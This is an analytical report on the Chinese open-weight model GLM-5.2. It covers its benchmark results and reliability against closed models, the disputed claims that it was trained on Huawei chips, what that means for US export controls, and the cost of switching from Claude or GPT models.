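| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 31.7 | 39.8 |
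| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | – | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.2's dominance score on FrontierSWE fell because it depends on which other models are tested, and stronger ones had been added. Its SWE-Marathon score rose by six points on a revised version of the test. Its DeepSWE score is the same to the decimal and probably dates from June, when each attempt was limited to two hours. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists a six-hour limit, so part of GLM-5.3's lead on DeepSWE may come from the extra time.

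Terminal-Bench 3.0 produced the most damaging result. It sets harder command-line jobs than version 2.1 and allows up to ten hours and 600 steps for each. GLM-5.2 solved 4.6%, while every other model with a score in Z.ai's table solved at least 17.4%. In the same table, GLM-5.2 was within eight points of all its rivals on version 2.1, which had become too easy to show how far apart the models were.

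Z.ai had an interest in making GLM-5.3 look like a large improvement, and a low score for GLM-5.2 helped. But the same table has one result in the older model's favour. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of 105 professional tasks with time limits of four to eight hours, GLM-5.2 completed 25 tasks (23.8%), the same as Fable 5, while Opus 4.8 completed two more (25.7%). All eight models completed between 25 and 30 tasks, so the test barely distinguishes them. On AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 41.0 to 26.2.

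Z.ai also has a private test in which agents work in complex development environments like those on a programmer's own machine. GLM-5.2 scored 23.4% on it at full effort, according to SemiAnalysis. Even by Z.ai's own test, then, the model is good enough for daily work only if somebody supervises it.

### Independent studies since June

Independent research groups have mostly found a larger gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models than the headline comparisons suggested. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which looks for questions that models unexpectedly get wrong, ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models on text, with a score of about 74%. Closed models were more accurate, even those with similar scores on established benchmarks. That fits Mowshowitz's view of benchmark scores as a ceiling, though the open models did better for the same spending.

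*PLE* (2026) tested agents on 85 problems from physical engineering in seven harnesses. GLM-5.2 scored between 22% and 25%, Fable 5 between 33% and 35%, and the newer Opus 5.5 between 47% and 51%. Changing the harness moved GLM-5.2's score by only three points, so choosing a better one would not have closed the gap with either model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scored only 14%, well below GLM-5.2.

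Its low price is also less of an advantage than it was in June. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use in which several agents can come into conflict, GLM-5.2 passed 14.7% of tasks for $120 and Opus 4.8 passed 22.8% for $2,933. That is a large saving for anyone who can accept the lower pass rate, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna passed more tasks than GLM-5.2 for less money (19.8% for $86).

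GLM-5.2 is therefore not on par with the best closed models. In June it came close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, and closer still in the votes on web pages, but it clearly trailed them on newly written tasks. The newest closed models have since moved much further ahead. By the autumn, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* showed Fable leading by 19 points on a harder version of the company's index.

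Later evidence better supports the broader view that open-weight agents can do useful daily work. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models in a working service that helps scientists build data-processing workflows. In repeated trials, the best scored 0.76 on building workflows, compared with 0.82 for Claude. The researchers had adapted the service's instructions to suit open-weight models, which suggests that some of the gap in ordinary use comes from tools written for closed models.

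### Reliability over many hours

An agent can work for hours and still fail to finish the job. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task in 36% of runs. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to 82%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so success on a long task also depends on how well they check their own work.

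Agents often check their own work badly. Desai and colleagues examined 526 failed runs by earlier models, including GLM-5.1, and found signs of poor checking in all but two. Better tests by the agent could plausibly have revealed the fault before it submitted its work. Some agents got stuck in loops, including one that repeated the same command 877 times in a row. Using more tokens didn't help. Of the runs that used the fewest tokens on a given task, 11.3% succeeded, compared with 8.3% of those that used the most.

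Repeated runs measure reliability more directly. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) gave each model three attempts at 100 game-development tasks. The table counts the tasks on which a model scored at least 95 out of 100.

| Model | In at least one run | In all three runs | Share repeated in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 | 29 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 (in OpenAI's Codex) | 27 | 10 | 37% |
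| GLM-5.2 | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16 | 3 | 19% |

At its best, GLM-5.2 was almost level with GPT-5.5 and not far behind Opus 4.8. But of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved only about a quarter in all three runs, while Opus 4.8 did so for half of its own. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to hand over a job and leave, though a user who tries a model once and shares the best results would hardly notice it.

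*scBench-Long* (2026) found something similar with fewer tasks, all long analyses of single-cell biology data. In the same harness, GLM-5.2 passed 6 of 63 runs and Opus 4.8 passed 13. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 21 tasks at least once but only one in all three attempts, while Opus 4.8 solved eight at least once and two every time. Neither model is dependable at this kind of work, and the samples are too small for a firm ranking. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each passed as many runs as GLM-5.2, which again fits Lambert's threshold better than parity.

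The time horizon, a measure from the research group METR, could help settle how reliable GLM-5.2 is. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR records how long professional engineers need for each of 228 software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a person four hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that the horizon is not how long the agent can work unattended. For overnight work, the horizon at 80% success would be more informative, and the horizon at 95% better still. METR does not appear to have published a figure for GLM-5.2 at any success rate.

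The new version of FrontierSWE would test the claim more directly. It has 34 tasks, lets an agent work for up to 20 hours on each and reports the worst of five runs as well as the average, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. It also scores each task from 0 to 100%, so a model's score no longer depends on which other models are ranked. If GLM-5.2's worst runs there came close to its average, Teortaxes would have good grounds for calling it solid.

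## The view that US chip controls have failed

Within days of the release, commentators cited GLM-5.2 as proof that US export controls on advanced chips had failed. Tom's Hardware wrote that the controls had "evidently failed" to keep a result like this out of China's reach. The argument has four premises:

1. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and cannot buy NVIDIA's best chips.
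2. It trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend processors, Huawei's family of AI chips.
3. GLM-5.2 is close to the best American models.
4. The United States restricts chip exports to prevent exactly that.

The third premise was roughly true in June, although GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models on newly written tasks. The second premise has by far the weakest evidence, and many defenders of the controls would reject the fourth.

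### The Entity List designation

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, announced the listing on 15 January 2025 in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), took effect the next day. It covers ten companies in the group, then called Zhipu, all on the grounds that their AI research advances China's military modernisation. Supplying them with any item subject to US export regulations requires a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

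A committee of several government departments makes these decisions by majority vote. It must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company acts against US interests. The rule doesn't include those facts for Zhipu, so outsiders cannot check the military allegation.

Zhipu immediately said that it strongly opposed the decision and that the decision lacked a factual basis (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*). In the full statement, which Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces, Zhipu wrote that the listing would not materially affect its business because it had mastered the core technology of large models from end to end. It described its history and products but did not mention military work or chips. Geopolitechs also reports a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement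 to more foreign-made goods, but Zhipu's entries in the Federal Register show no such footnote.

The listing made it much harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, but it doesn't prove that the company stopped using them. Z.ai could keep the chips it already owned. Until November 2026, Chinese laboratories could also use US chips by renting computing power in third countries, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

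### How a claim about inference became a claim about training

"Training" can mean pre-training or post-training, which place different demands on chips. Pre-training requires thousands of chips to exchange updates continuously. Post-training is the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inference, which is separate from training, means running the finished model to answer users. GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5, so whether Z.ai trained it only on Huawei chips depends largely on which chips the company used to train GLM-5.

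On 11 February, the day Z.ai released GLM-5, Reuters summarised the company's press release and wrote that the model was "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Some readers took "for inference" to describe the chips' original purpose, and concluded that Z.ai had now used them for training as well. Other reports of the launch favour the narrower reading, that Z.ai used the chips only for inference. A digest attached to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) mentions "deep inference adaptation" with Chinese chipmakers, and DIGITIMES reported that Z.ai said GLM-5 was highly compatible with seven makes of Chinese chip.

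The stronger claim was circulating by 16 February. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that lists the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 in its byline, reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building models. It cited two other websites, WinBuzzer and Digital Applied, and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim. But a Digital Applied page lists GLM-5's training hardware as unconfirmed and notes that Reuters had written about inference. Either Digital Applied changed its account or The Machine Herald misread it.

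The figure of 100,000 Ascend 910B chips dates back to at least 22 February, when the website Intelligibberish published *GLM-5: China's 744B Open-Source Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*. Nobody has traced the number to Z.ai, Huawei or a named witness. AI-Radar presented the story of Huawei hardware and MindSpore as a rumour. A post on Hugging Face, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, attributed the story to Reuters, which had not reported it. The post noted that Z.ai had not confirmed the claim but still concluded that GLM-5 achieved its results "on domestic Chinese hardware".

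In June, TensorFeed extended the claim to GLM-5.2 on the grounds that Z.ai "has not contradicted" it. Tom's Hardware went further and attributed the claims about 100,000 chips and MindSpore to Z.ai itself. This made the figure sound official, but the article quoted no statement from Z.ai, none is publicly known, and no new evidence had appeared.

### What Z.ai's own documents show

The chapter on Chinese chips in the technical report *GLM-5* covers only running the finished model. Z.ai compressed most of the model's parameters to four bits so that GLM-5 would fit on a single Huawei Atlas 800T A3 server. It also wrote faster routines for sparse attention on Ascend chips, including one that merges 13 small operations into one. Z.ai reports that one such Chinese server performs about as well as two "international" ones and halves deployment costs for long texts. The chapter on pre-training describes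 at length how Z.ai saved memory and spread the work across chips, but it doesn't name the chips.

Several details about reinforcement learning are hard to reconcile with the popular account. For sparse attention, Z.ai adopted a slower but consistent routine, torch.topk, which is part of the PyTorch framework. PyTorch can run on Huawei's Ascend chips through an adapter, so its use doesn't rule them out, but it does contradict the claim that Z.ai used MindSpore throughout. The faster routines that had disrupted training included some written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. Ascend chips don't run CUDA, so Z.ai very probably ran at least those experiments on other hardware.

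Number formats are another clue. During reinforcement learning, GLM-5 generated its practice answers in FP8, an 8-bit format. Cunningham (2026) notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that neither the Ascend 910B nor the newer 910C supports FP8 natively. Developers can convert FP8 models to another 8-bit format, as DeepSeek has done, but the *GLM-5* paper mentions no conversion during reinforcement learning.

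One design choice suggests that Z.ai had chips other than NVIDIA's H800 in mind. *GLM-5* argues that DeepSeek-V3's number of attention heads suits the H800 but not other chips. Z.ai therefore cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduced the computation needed to write answers and left the training computation unchanged. That would help on Ascend, but also on NVIDIA's H20, a chip with reduced computing power for the Chinese market.

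The documents contain even less information about GLM-5.2. 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026) covers only "online inference" in its account of Z.ai's announcement. The company had adapted this to Ascend and seven other Chinese platforms by launch day.

### GLM-Image and the sceptics' case

Z.ai has shown that it will advertise when it trains a model on Huawei chips. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image-generation model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The South China Morning Post then quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying it was "still to be determined" whether the chips could train flagship models such as GLM-5. GLM-5 came out less than a month later. If the source was right, Z.ai can hardly have been close to finishing a full pre-training run on Ascend at the time.

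Sceptics therefore treat the company's silence about its training chips as important evidence. Training one of the world's best open-weight models without American chips would have been a triumph for Z.ai, Huawei and Beijing's industrial policy, so Z.ai had strong reason to announce it. A company on the Entity List also has good reason not to discuss any NVIDIA chips it uses. The silence fits the sceptics' account much better, though it doesn't prove it.

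Z.ai or its research partners had access to NVIDIA hardware. *IndexCache*, a paper by Tsinghua and Z.ai researchers, reports speed tests of its method on H100 chips. The chips may have belonged to the university, and the experiments were far smaller than GLM-5.2's training. They still conflict with Tom's Hardware's claim that no NVIDIA silicon was used "at any stage", if "any stage" includes the research behind the model.

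Other Chinese companies have also preferred American chips for their largest training runs. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to choose Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips for training delayed DeepSeek's next model. *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (Mo, Pan and Chen, 2026) reports that Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, said in March that the company was speeding up its use of domestic chips to meet demand that had risen since February. His comparison of those chips with the best foreign ones covered only inference.

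### Could Z.ai have done it?

Pre-training GLM-5 on Ascend would have been technically possible. The best precedent is LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan didn't name the chip but disclosed that it had less memory than an H800, which suggests something like the Ascend 910B. Cunningham found Meituan's account feasible and consistent, though impossible to verify from outside.

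Cunningham's figures for LongCat also allow a rough estimate for GLM-5. A common approximation for the computation needed in training is:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For LongCat, this gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and Cunningham estimates the run needed 1.7 million chip-days. GLM-5, with 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, would have needed about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.2 million chip-days at the same efficiency. That would take 100,000 chips about 12 days, or 10,000 chips about four months. Z.ai could therefore have trained GLM-5 on a much smaller cluster than the one in the story.

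A cluster of 100,000 chips would also have been enormous for Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 AI chips, so the cluster would have equalled about an eighth of them. The same article, based on a July Bloomberg report, gives the best evidence that Z.ai is now moving its training to Chinese chips. According to one unnamed person, Z.ai had partly opened a data centre with only Chinese chips to train its GLM models, and had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and Bloomberg did not name the chips, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

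Tom's Hardware inferred that the supplier was probably Huawei, partly because Z.ai had "purportedly" trained GLM-5.2 on Ascend. The inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the claim about GLM-5.2's training, so it isn't separate evidence for that claim. The data centre also opened after Z.ai had finished the model.

The table sets out how good the evidence is for each claim.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assessment |
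|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 can run on Ascend | Z.ai's announcements and detailed engineering notes | Well supported |
| Z.ai trained GLM-Image on Ascend | Z.ai's own announcement | Credible |
| Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5 only on Ascend | Secondary reports that cite one another | Possible but unproven |
| Z.ai used only Ascend for GLM-5's post-training | None, and the CUDA and FP8 details count against it | Probably false |
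| It used 100,000 Ascend 910B chips with MindSpore | No traceable source | Unsupported |
| It used only Ascend for the further training of GLM-5.2 | A claim about GLM-5 that writers carried over | Unsupported |
| It has since opened a training site with only Chinese chips | One unnamed person, through Bloomberg | Plausible |

### What would follow if the claim were true

Even if Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, that wouldn't prove TensorFeed's claim that the whole production chain lay beyond the reach of US controls. BusinessWorld reported in January 2025 that a chip inside an Ascend 910B system matched one that the Chinese company Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. At least some 910B systems may therefore contain chips that Huawei obtained despite the controls, which would indicate poor enforcement more than Chinese self-sufficiency.

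Critics of the controls also have a better argument that doesn't depend on the Huawei claim. Z.ai either used Ascend chips as a substitute for NVIDIA's or got NVIDIA chips despite the restrictions. In both cases, the controls didn't stop a listed company from building a model close to the frontier.

This is true, but not all defenders of the controls promised that they would stop such models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted more than a year before GLM-5.2 that Chinese models would probably match American ones. It said the US advantage lay in total computing power, which determines how widely a country can use AI as well as how good its best model is. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise describes the controls as a way to limit access to the computing power that future systems will need. By its figures, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and training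 a model may take millions by 2030.

Judged by that aim, the controls look more effective. Cunningham compared NVIDIA's GB300 with Huawei's recent Ascend chips:

| Measure | Advantage of one GB300 over one Ascend |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 times |
| Raw computation and inference in practice | About 3 to 5 times |
| Training of frontier models in practice | About 8 to 10 times |

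The gap is widest in training, which requires chips to do more arithmetic and constantly exchange results. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in roughly 49 days, while the same number of GB300s might need only five. The final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's computation. A laboratory with slower chips can finish that run by waiting longer, but it has to give up many of the experiments that come before it.

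Huawei does better on energy. Cunningham found that its 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, so a country with plentiful electricity and enough chips could serve users cheaply. Overall, he thinks the controls raise costs and slow developers down, but increasingly affect how Chinese companies build their models, no longer whether they can. That is probably the best case against the controls, and it doesn't depend on the disputed story about GLM-5.2.

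### The shortage of chips and Huawei's Horinger site

The number of chips matters even more than the speed of each one. Huawei's Ascend chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's lead in computation per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 implies that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as NVIDIA that year.

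The Council on Foreign Relations cites the shortage as a reason to keep the controls. It calculates that if the United States exported three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029. If that is right, the existing restrictions must still be keeping a great deal of computing power out of China.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of the scale China has reached. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts for its computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this measure is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so it doesn't account for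 differences in software and networking.

Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March to 81,000 in August. Even so, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts it at about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

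Horinger's capacity is also a check on the claims about Z.ai. An Ascend 910B has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so 100,000 of them would have given Z.ai the equivalent of more than 30,000 H100s. When GLM-5 appeared in February, all of Horinger, one of Huawei's own flagship sites, had the equivalent of 19,000. A gigawatt at Horinger's efficiency would equal about 476,000 H100s, nearly six times what Horinger has today. The gigawatt in Bloomberg's report is therefore almost certainly the planned size of Z.ai's data centre, not the hardware already running there.

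Chinese developers say they have adapted. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls the chip shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Part of the burden on laboratories is the time their engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips. But export controls and the Entity List had become the main complaint, ahead of tariffs. Removal from the list was the gesture Chinese participants requested most often, which suggests that the restrictions still hurt.

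### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.ai's next large model may show more clearly what the controls can do. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. One of the people said that new US restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

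The new restrictions concern rented computing power. KIberblick explains that anyone who supplies US chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule was due to appear in the Federal Register on 19 November, too late to explain why a model of this size wasn't ready that month, since Z.ai would already have needed to complete most of the training. The rule could explain a further delay, but the original delay probably had other causes.

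The report is also hard to reconcile with the view that Z.ai needs no American chips. If the company trained its models entirely on Chinese hardware at home, a rule about renting US chips abroad should have little effect on its schedule. The simplest explanation is that Z.ai had counted on foreign computing power for at least some of the work on GLM-5.5. The report supports the sceptics, but it relies on anonymous sources and is only indirect evidence about GLM-5.2.

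### Learning from American models

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives a second reason for the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their safeguards against distillation, meaning training a model on the output of a competitor's model. American critics suspect that Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on this shortcut. Mowshowitz, for example, suspects that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on Claude's output.

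*GLM-5* documents a milder use of American models. Z.ai used them to help choose problems for reinforcement learning, and calls them "stronger teacher models". Despite the name, Z.ai doesn't say that it trained GLM-5 on their answers, and choosing problems requires far less of their output than distillation does.

Z.ai comes closest to replying in the same document, where it writes that it strictly filtered AI-generated text out of its math and science pre-training data. This doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because a company could still use Claude's output in post-training, where a model learns how to behave as an agent. GLM-5.2's tendency to call itself Claude doesn't prove that Z.ai did this, since a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages that quote Claude. Anthropic's access records, or the examples Z.ai used for fine-tuning, would be much better evidence.

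If GLM-5.2 was distilled from US models, it would be weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency, because some of its ability would come from work that American companies did on American chips. It would also show a limit of chip controls, which can't stop anyone from training a model on text that a US model has already produced. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding their own safeguards for that reason.

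### What would settle the dispute

To settle the question of training, Z.ai would need to publish the type and number of chips it used for each stage of GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, how long they ran and who owned them. Meituan's disclosures about LongCat are a useful start because they included details on memory and networking that Cunningham could test. But Meituan left out the length of the run, the share of the chips' computing power it used and the failure rate. An independent auditor could compare Z.ai's figures with its training logs, rental contracts and electricity bills. The logs would be especially helpful because they normally record which devices ran each job.

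Even with full disclosure about GLM-5.2, we could not tell whether the controls worked, because that depends on what Z.ai would have built without them. To estimate that, researchers would need the company's original computing budgets and a list of the experiments and models it postponed for lack of chips. GLM-5.5 offers a more practical test. If Z.ai can show that it trained a competitive 3-trillion-parameter model on its Chinese-only site by early 2027, the case that the controls have lost most of their effect will be much stronger than it was in June.

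## The case for switching from Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers and companies gave two main reasons for moving work from Claude or GPT models to GLM-5.2. It was much cheaper, and nobody could take it away from users who had downloaded it. *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 July carried by AsiaOne, includes both. Agents use so many tokens that businesses faced high, unpredictable bills and wanted something cheaper. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said developers were also increasingly aware of the "significant risk" of relying only on closed American models.

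### Prices in June

Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and Willison found that almost all other hosts charged the same. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. GLM-5.2's output was therefore 82% cheaper than Opus's and 85% cheaper than GPT-5.5's. These output prices roughly match press reports that GLM-5.2 cost a fifth or a sixth as much as its American rivals.

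Prices varied widely among open-weight models. In July, Fortune (2026) listed output prices of $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $15 for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Z.ai hadn't cut its prices to win customers. Its earlier price list, *Pricing*, already had GLM-5.1 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, at least twice what it charged for GLM-4.7 ($0.60 and $2.20).

### The cost of one coding job

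Comparing output prices overstates the saving, because most of an agent's bill is for having the model reread its own work. For example, an agent might finish a coding job in about 20 steps, sending 200,000 new tokens of code and tool results, resending 2 million tokens that the host has already cached, and writing 40,000 tokens. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million cached input tokens. This example assumes that the closed models charge a tenth of their normal input price, or $0.50 per million.

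| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input (200,000 tokens) | $0.28 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached input (2 million) | $0.52 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Output (40,000) | $0.18 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| **Whole job** | **$0.98** | **$3.00** | **$3.20** |
| If GLM-5.2 needs 50% more input and twice the output | $1.55 | $3.00 | $3.20 |
| The same, per solved task | $3.53 | $5.08 | $4.78 |

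GLM-5.2 costs about a third as much as either rival on this job. Its price advantage is smallest for cached text, which makes up more than half of that cost.

The fifth row allows for GLM-5.2's long reasoning. Puter's *Z.ai GLM API Pricing* (2026) says that Z.ai bills reasoning at the same rate as the visible answer, so longer reasoning costs more even if the final code is the same length. Taking more steps would also add input. With these assumptions, GLM-5.2 costs about half as much as the others.

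The last row includes the cost of failed attempts. It uses the success rates from Datacurve's DeepSWE test, which were 44% for GLM-5.2, 59% for Opus 4.8 and 67% for GPT-5.5. If every attempt has the same chance of success, GLM-5.2 needs an average of 2.3 attempts per solved task and Opus needs 1.7. This narrows GLM-5.2's price advantage to 31% over Opus and 26% over GPT-5.5. In practice, a model that fails once on a task is more likely to fail on it again, so relying on retries costs more than this for all three.

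The time people spend dealing with failed attempts can easily cancel the rest of the saving. GLM-5.2 saves $1.56 per solved task compared with Opus, but produces about 0.58 more failures. If someone has to find and discard each failed attempt, the saving disappears once this takes $2.70 of work per failure, or less than three minutes at $60 an hour. Automatic tests that catch failures are therefore worth more to a GLM-5.2 user than a further cut in the token price.

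The assumption about longer runs probably understates GLM-5.2's cost advantage over Opus. In Datacurve's runs, Opus cost 3.4 times as much per attempt as GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.5 cost 1.8 times as much. After two weeks of use, the developer Martin Alderson similarly wrote in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* (2026) that he would be "very surprised" if the model weren't more than 50% cheaper for nearly all work, even with its extra tokens.

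### Access that nobody can withdraw

The Fable 5 suspension was the best example for the argument about control. On 23 June, while the model was still offline, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on US technology. Later that month, OpenAI held back several new models under government pressure, according to Quartz (2026). Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, questioned whether anyone could know which model would be top in three weeks.

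Some companies also want to adapt a model or keep it from changing. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face sees businesses moving to cheaper AI systems that they can control and customise, often Chinese ones, as 许超 (Xu Chao) reports in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*.

How well GLM-5.2's users are protected from losing access depends on where they run it. A company with the weights on its own machines can keep using the model whatever Z.ai or the US government does. Customers of an outside host can move to another with the same model if they lose that host. Z.ai's subscribers have the least protection. The company now automatically sends Coding Plan requests for GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so a programmer who tested a workflow on the older model gets a different one. The open licence lets other hosts keep offering GLM-5.2, and 24 still did on OpenRouter in mid-November.

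The suspension is a weaker reason to make GLM-5.2 the main model. Anthropic's customers still had the stronger Opus 4.8, so a company worried about another order could have stayed with it and kept GLM-5.2 as a backup.

Switching models takes little work. Z.ai and the American host Fireworks accept requests in the formats that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools use. In Claude Code or Codex, a developer changes the server address, enters a new key and selects the model. Alderson could hardly tell he wasn't using Opus, except that GLM-5.2 answered more slowly and couldn't accept images.

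Web search, which his agents used in nearly every session, was a less obvious gap. Anthropic and OpenAI include it in what they sell, but a comparison of price and test scores alone wouldn't show that. Z.ai's replacement search tool was "pretty awful and slow", and Fireworks had none. He got round this by having the agent search from the command line.

### Z.ai's service and its rationed subscription

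Developers can use Z.ai's own service without special hardware. They can pay by the token or subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, which *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* listed at $12.60 to $112 a month in June. The plan now starts at $18. The $12.60 price is exactly 30% less, so it may have been a discounted rate.

The savings in the table don't apply to a programmer who pays Anthropic a flat subscription fee, because that programmer isn't charged $3.00 for the example job. The savings apply mainly to companies that pay by the token and to individuals who run out of their subscription allowance.

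Z.ai also rations what subscribers can use. Each plan has a limit on credits that refreshes five hours after use and another that resets every seven days. Z.ai calculates the credits for a job on GLM-5.3 as follows:

credits = (6.9 × new input + 1.7 × cached input + 24 × output) / 10,000

The example job would use 574 credits at peak times and half as many at other times. Peak hours are 2 pm to 6 pm on weekdays in Singapore, which in winter is 1 am to 5 am in New York and 7 am to 11 am in Paris. American users therefore get more from the same plan than Europeans.

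Z.ai says subscribers can save up to 92% compared with its standard GLM-5.3 prices. Saving that much requires using the full allowance at off-peak times. A subscriber who uses only a tenth of the allowance would pay about 80% of the standard price, and one with a large, urgent job may run out of credits before finishing it.

Capacity was already a problem before GLM-5.2. In February, Z.ai raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers because so many programmers were joining, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). Alderson thinks the plan's data-use terms rule it out for most professional work anyway.

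### American and European hosts

Companies that don't want to send their data to Z.ai can pay another host by the token. Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced an American option on the day Z.ai released the weights, though with a context window of 262,144 tokens, a quarter of the model's maximum.

OpenRouter's GLM-5.2 page, *Z.ai*, lists two hosts for customers who need their requests to stay in Europe. Inceptron charges the original $1.40 and $4.40, and the French AI developer Mistral charges 10% more. If neither is available, OpenRouter returns an error instead of sending the request elsewhere. This service requires a business or enterprise plan.

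Competition between hosts has pushed many prices down since June. The next table updates the cost of the example job using mid-November rates. It adds GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller successor that Z.ai released in August, at the host Doubleword's rates. It also adds Fable 5 at its summer price of about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

| Model and host | New input / cached input / output, per million tokens | Example job |
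|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's June price | $1.40 / $0.26 / $4.40 | $0.98 |
| GLM-5.2 at Mistral | $1.54 / $0.15 / $4.84 | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.2 at its busiest host on OpenRouter | $0.62 / $0.14 / $2.42 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 with the largest discount | $0.19 / $0.04 / $0.59 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash at Doubleword | $0.15 / $0.03 / $0.50 | $0.11 |
| Claude Fable 5 in summer | $10 / $1 (assumed) / $50 | $6.00 |

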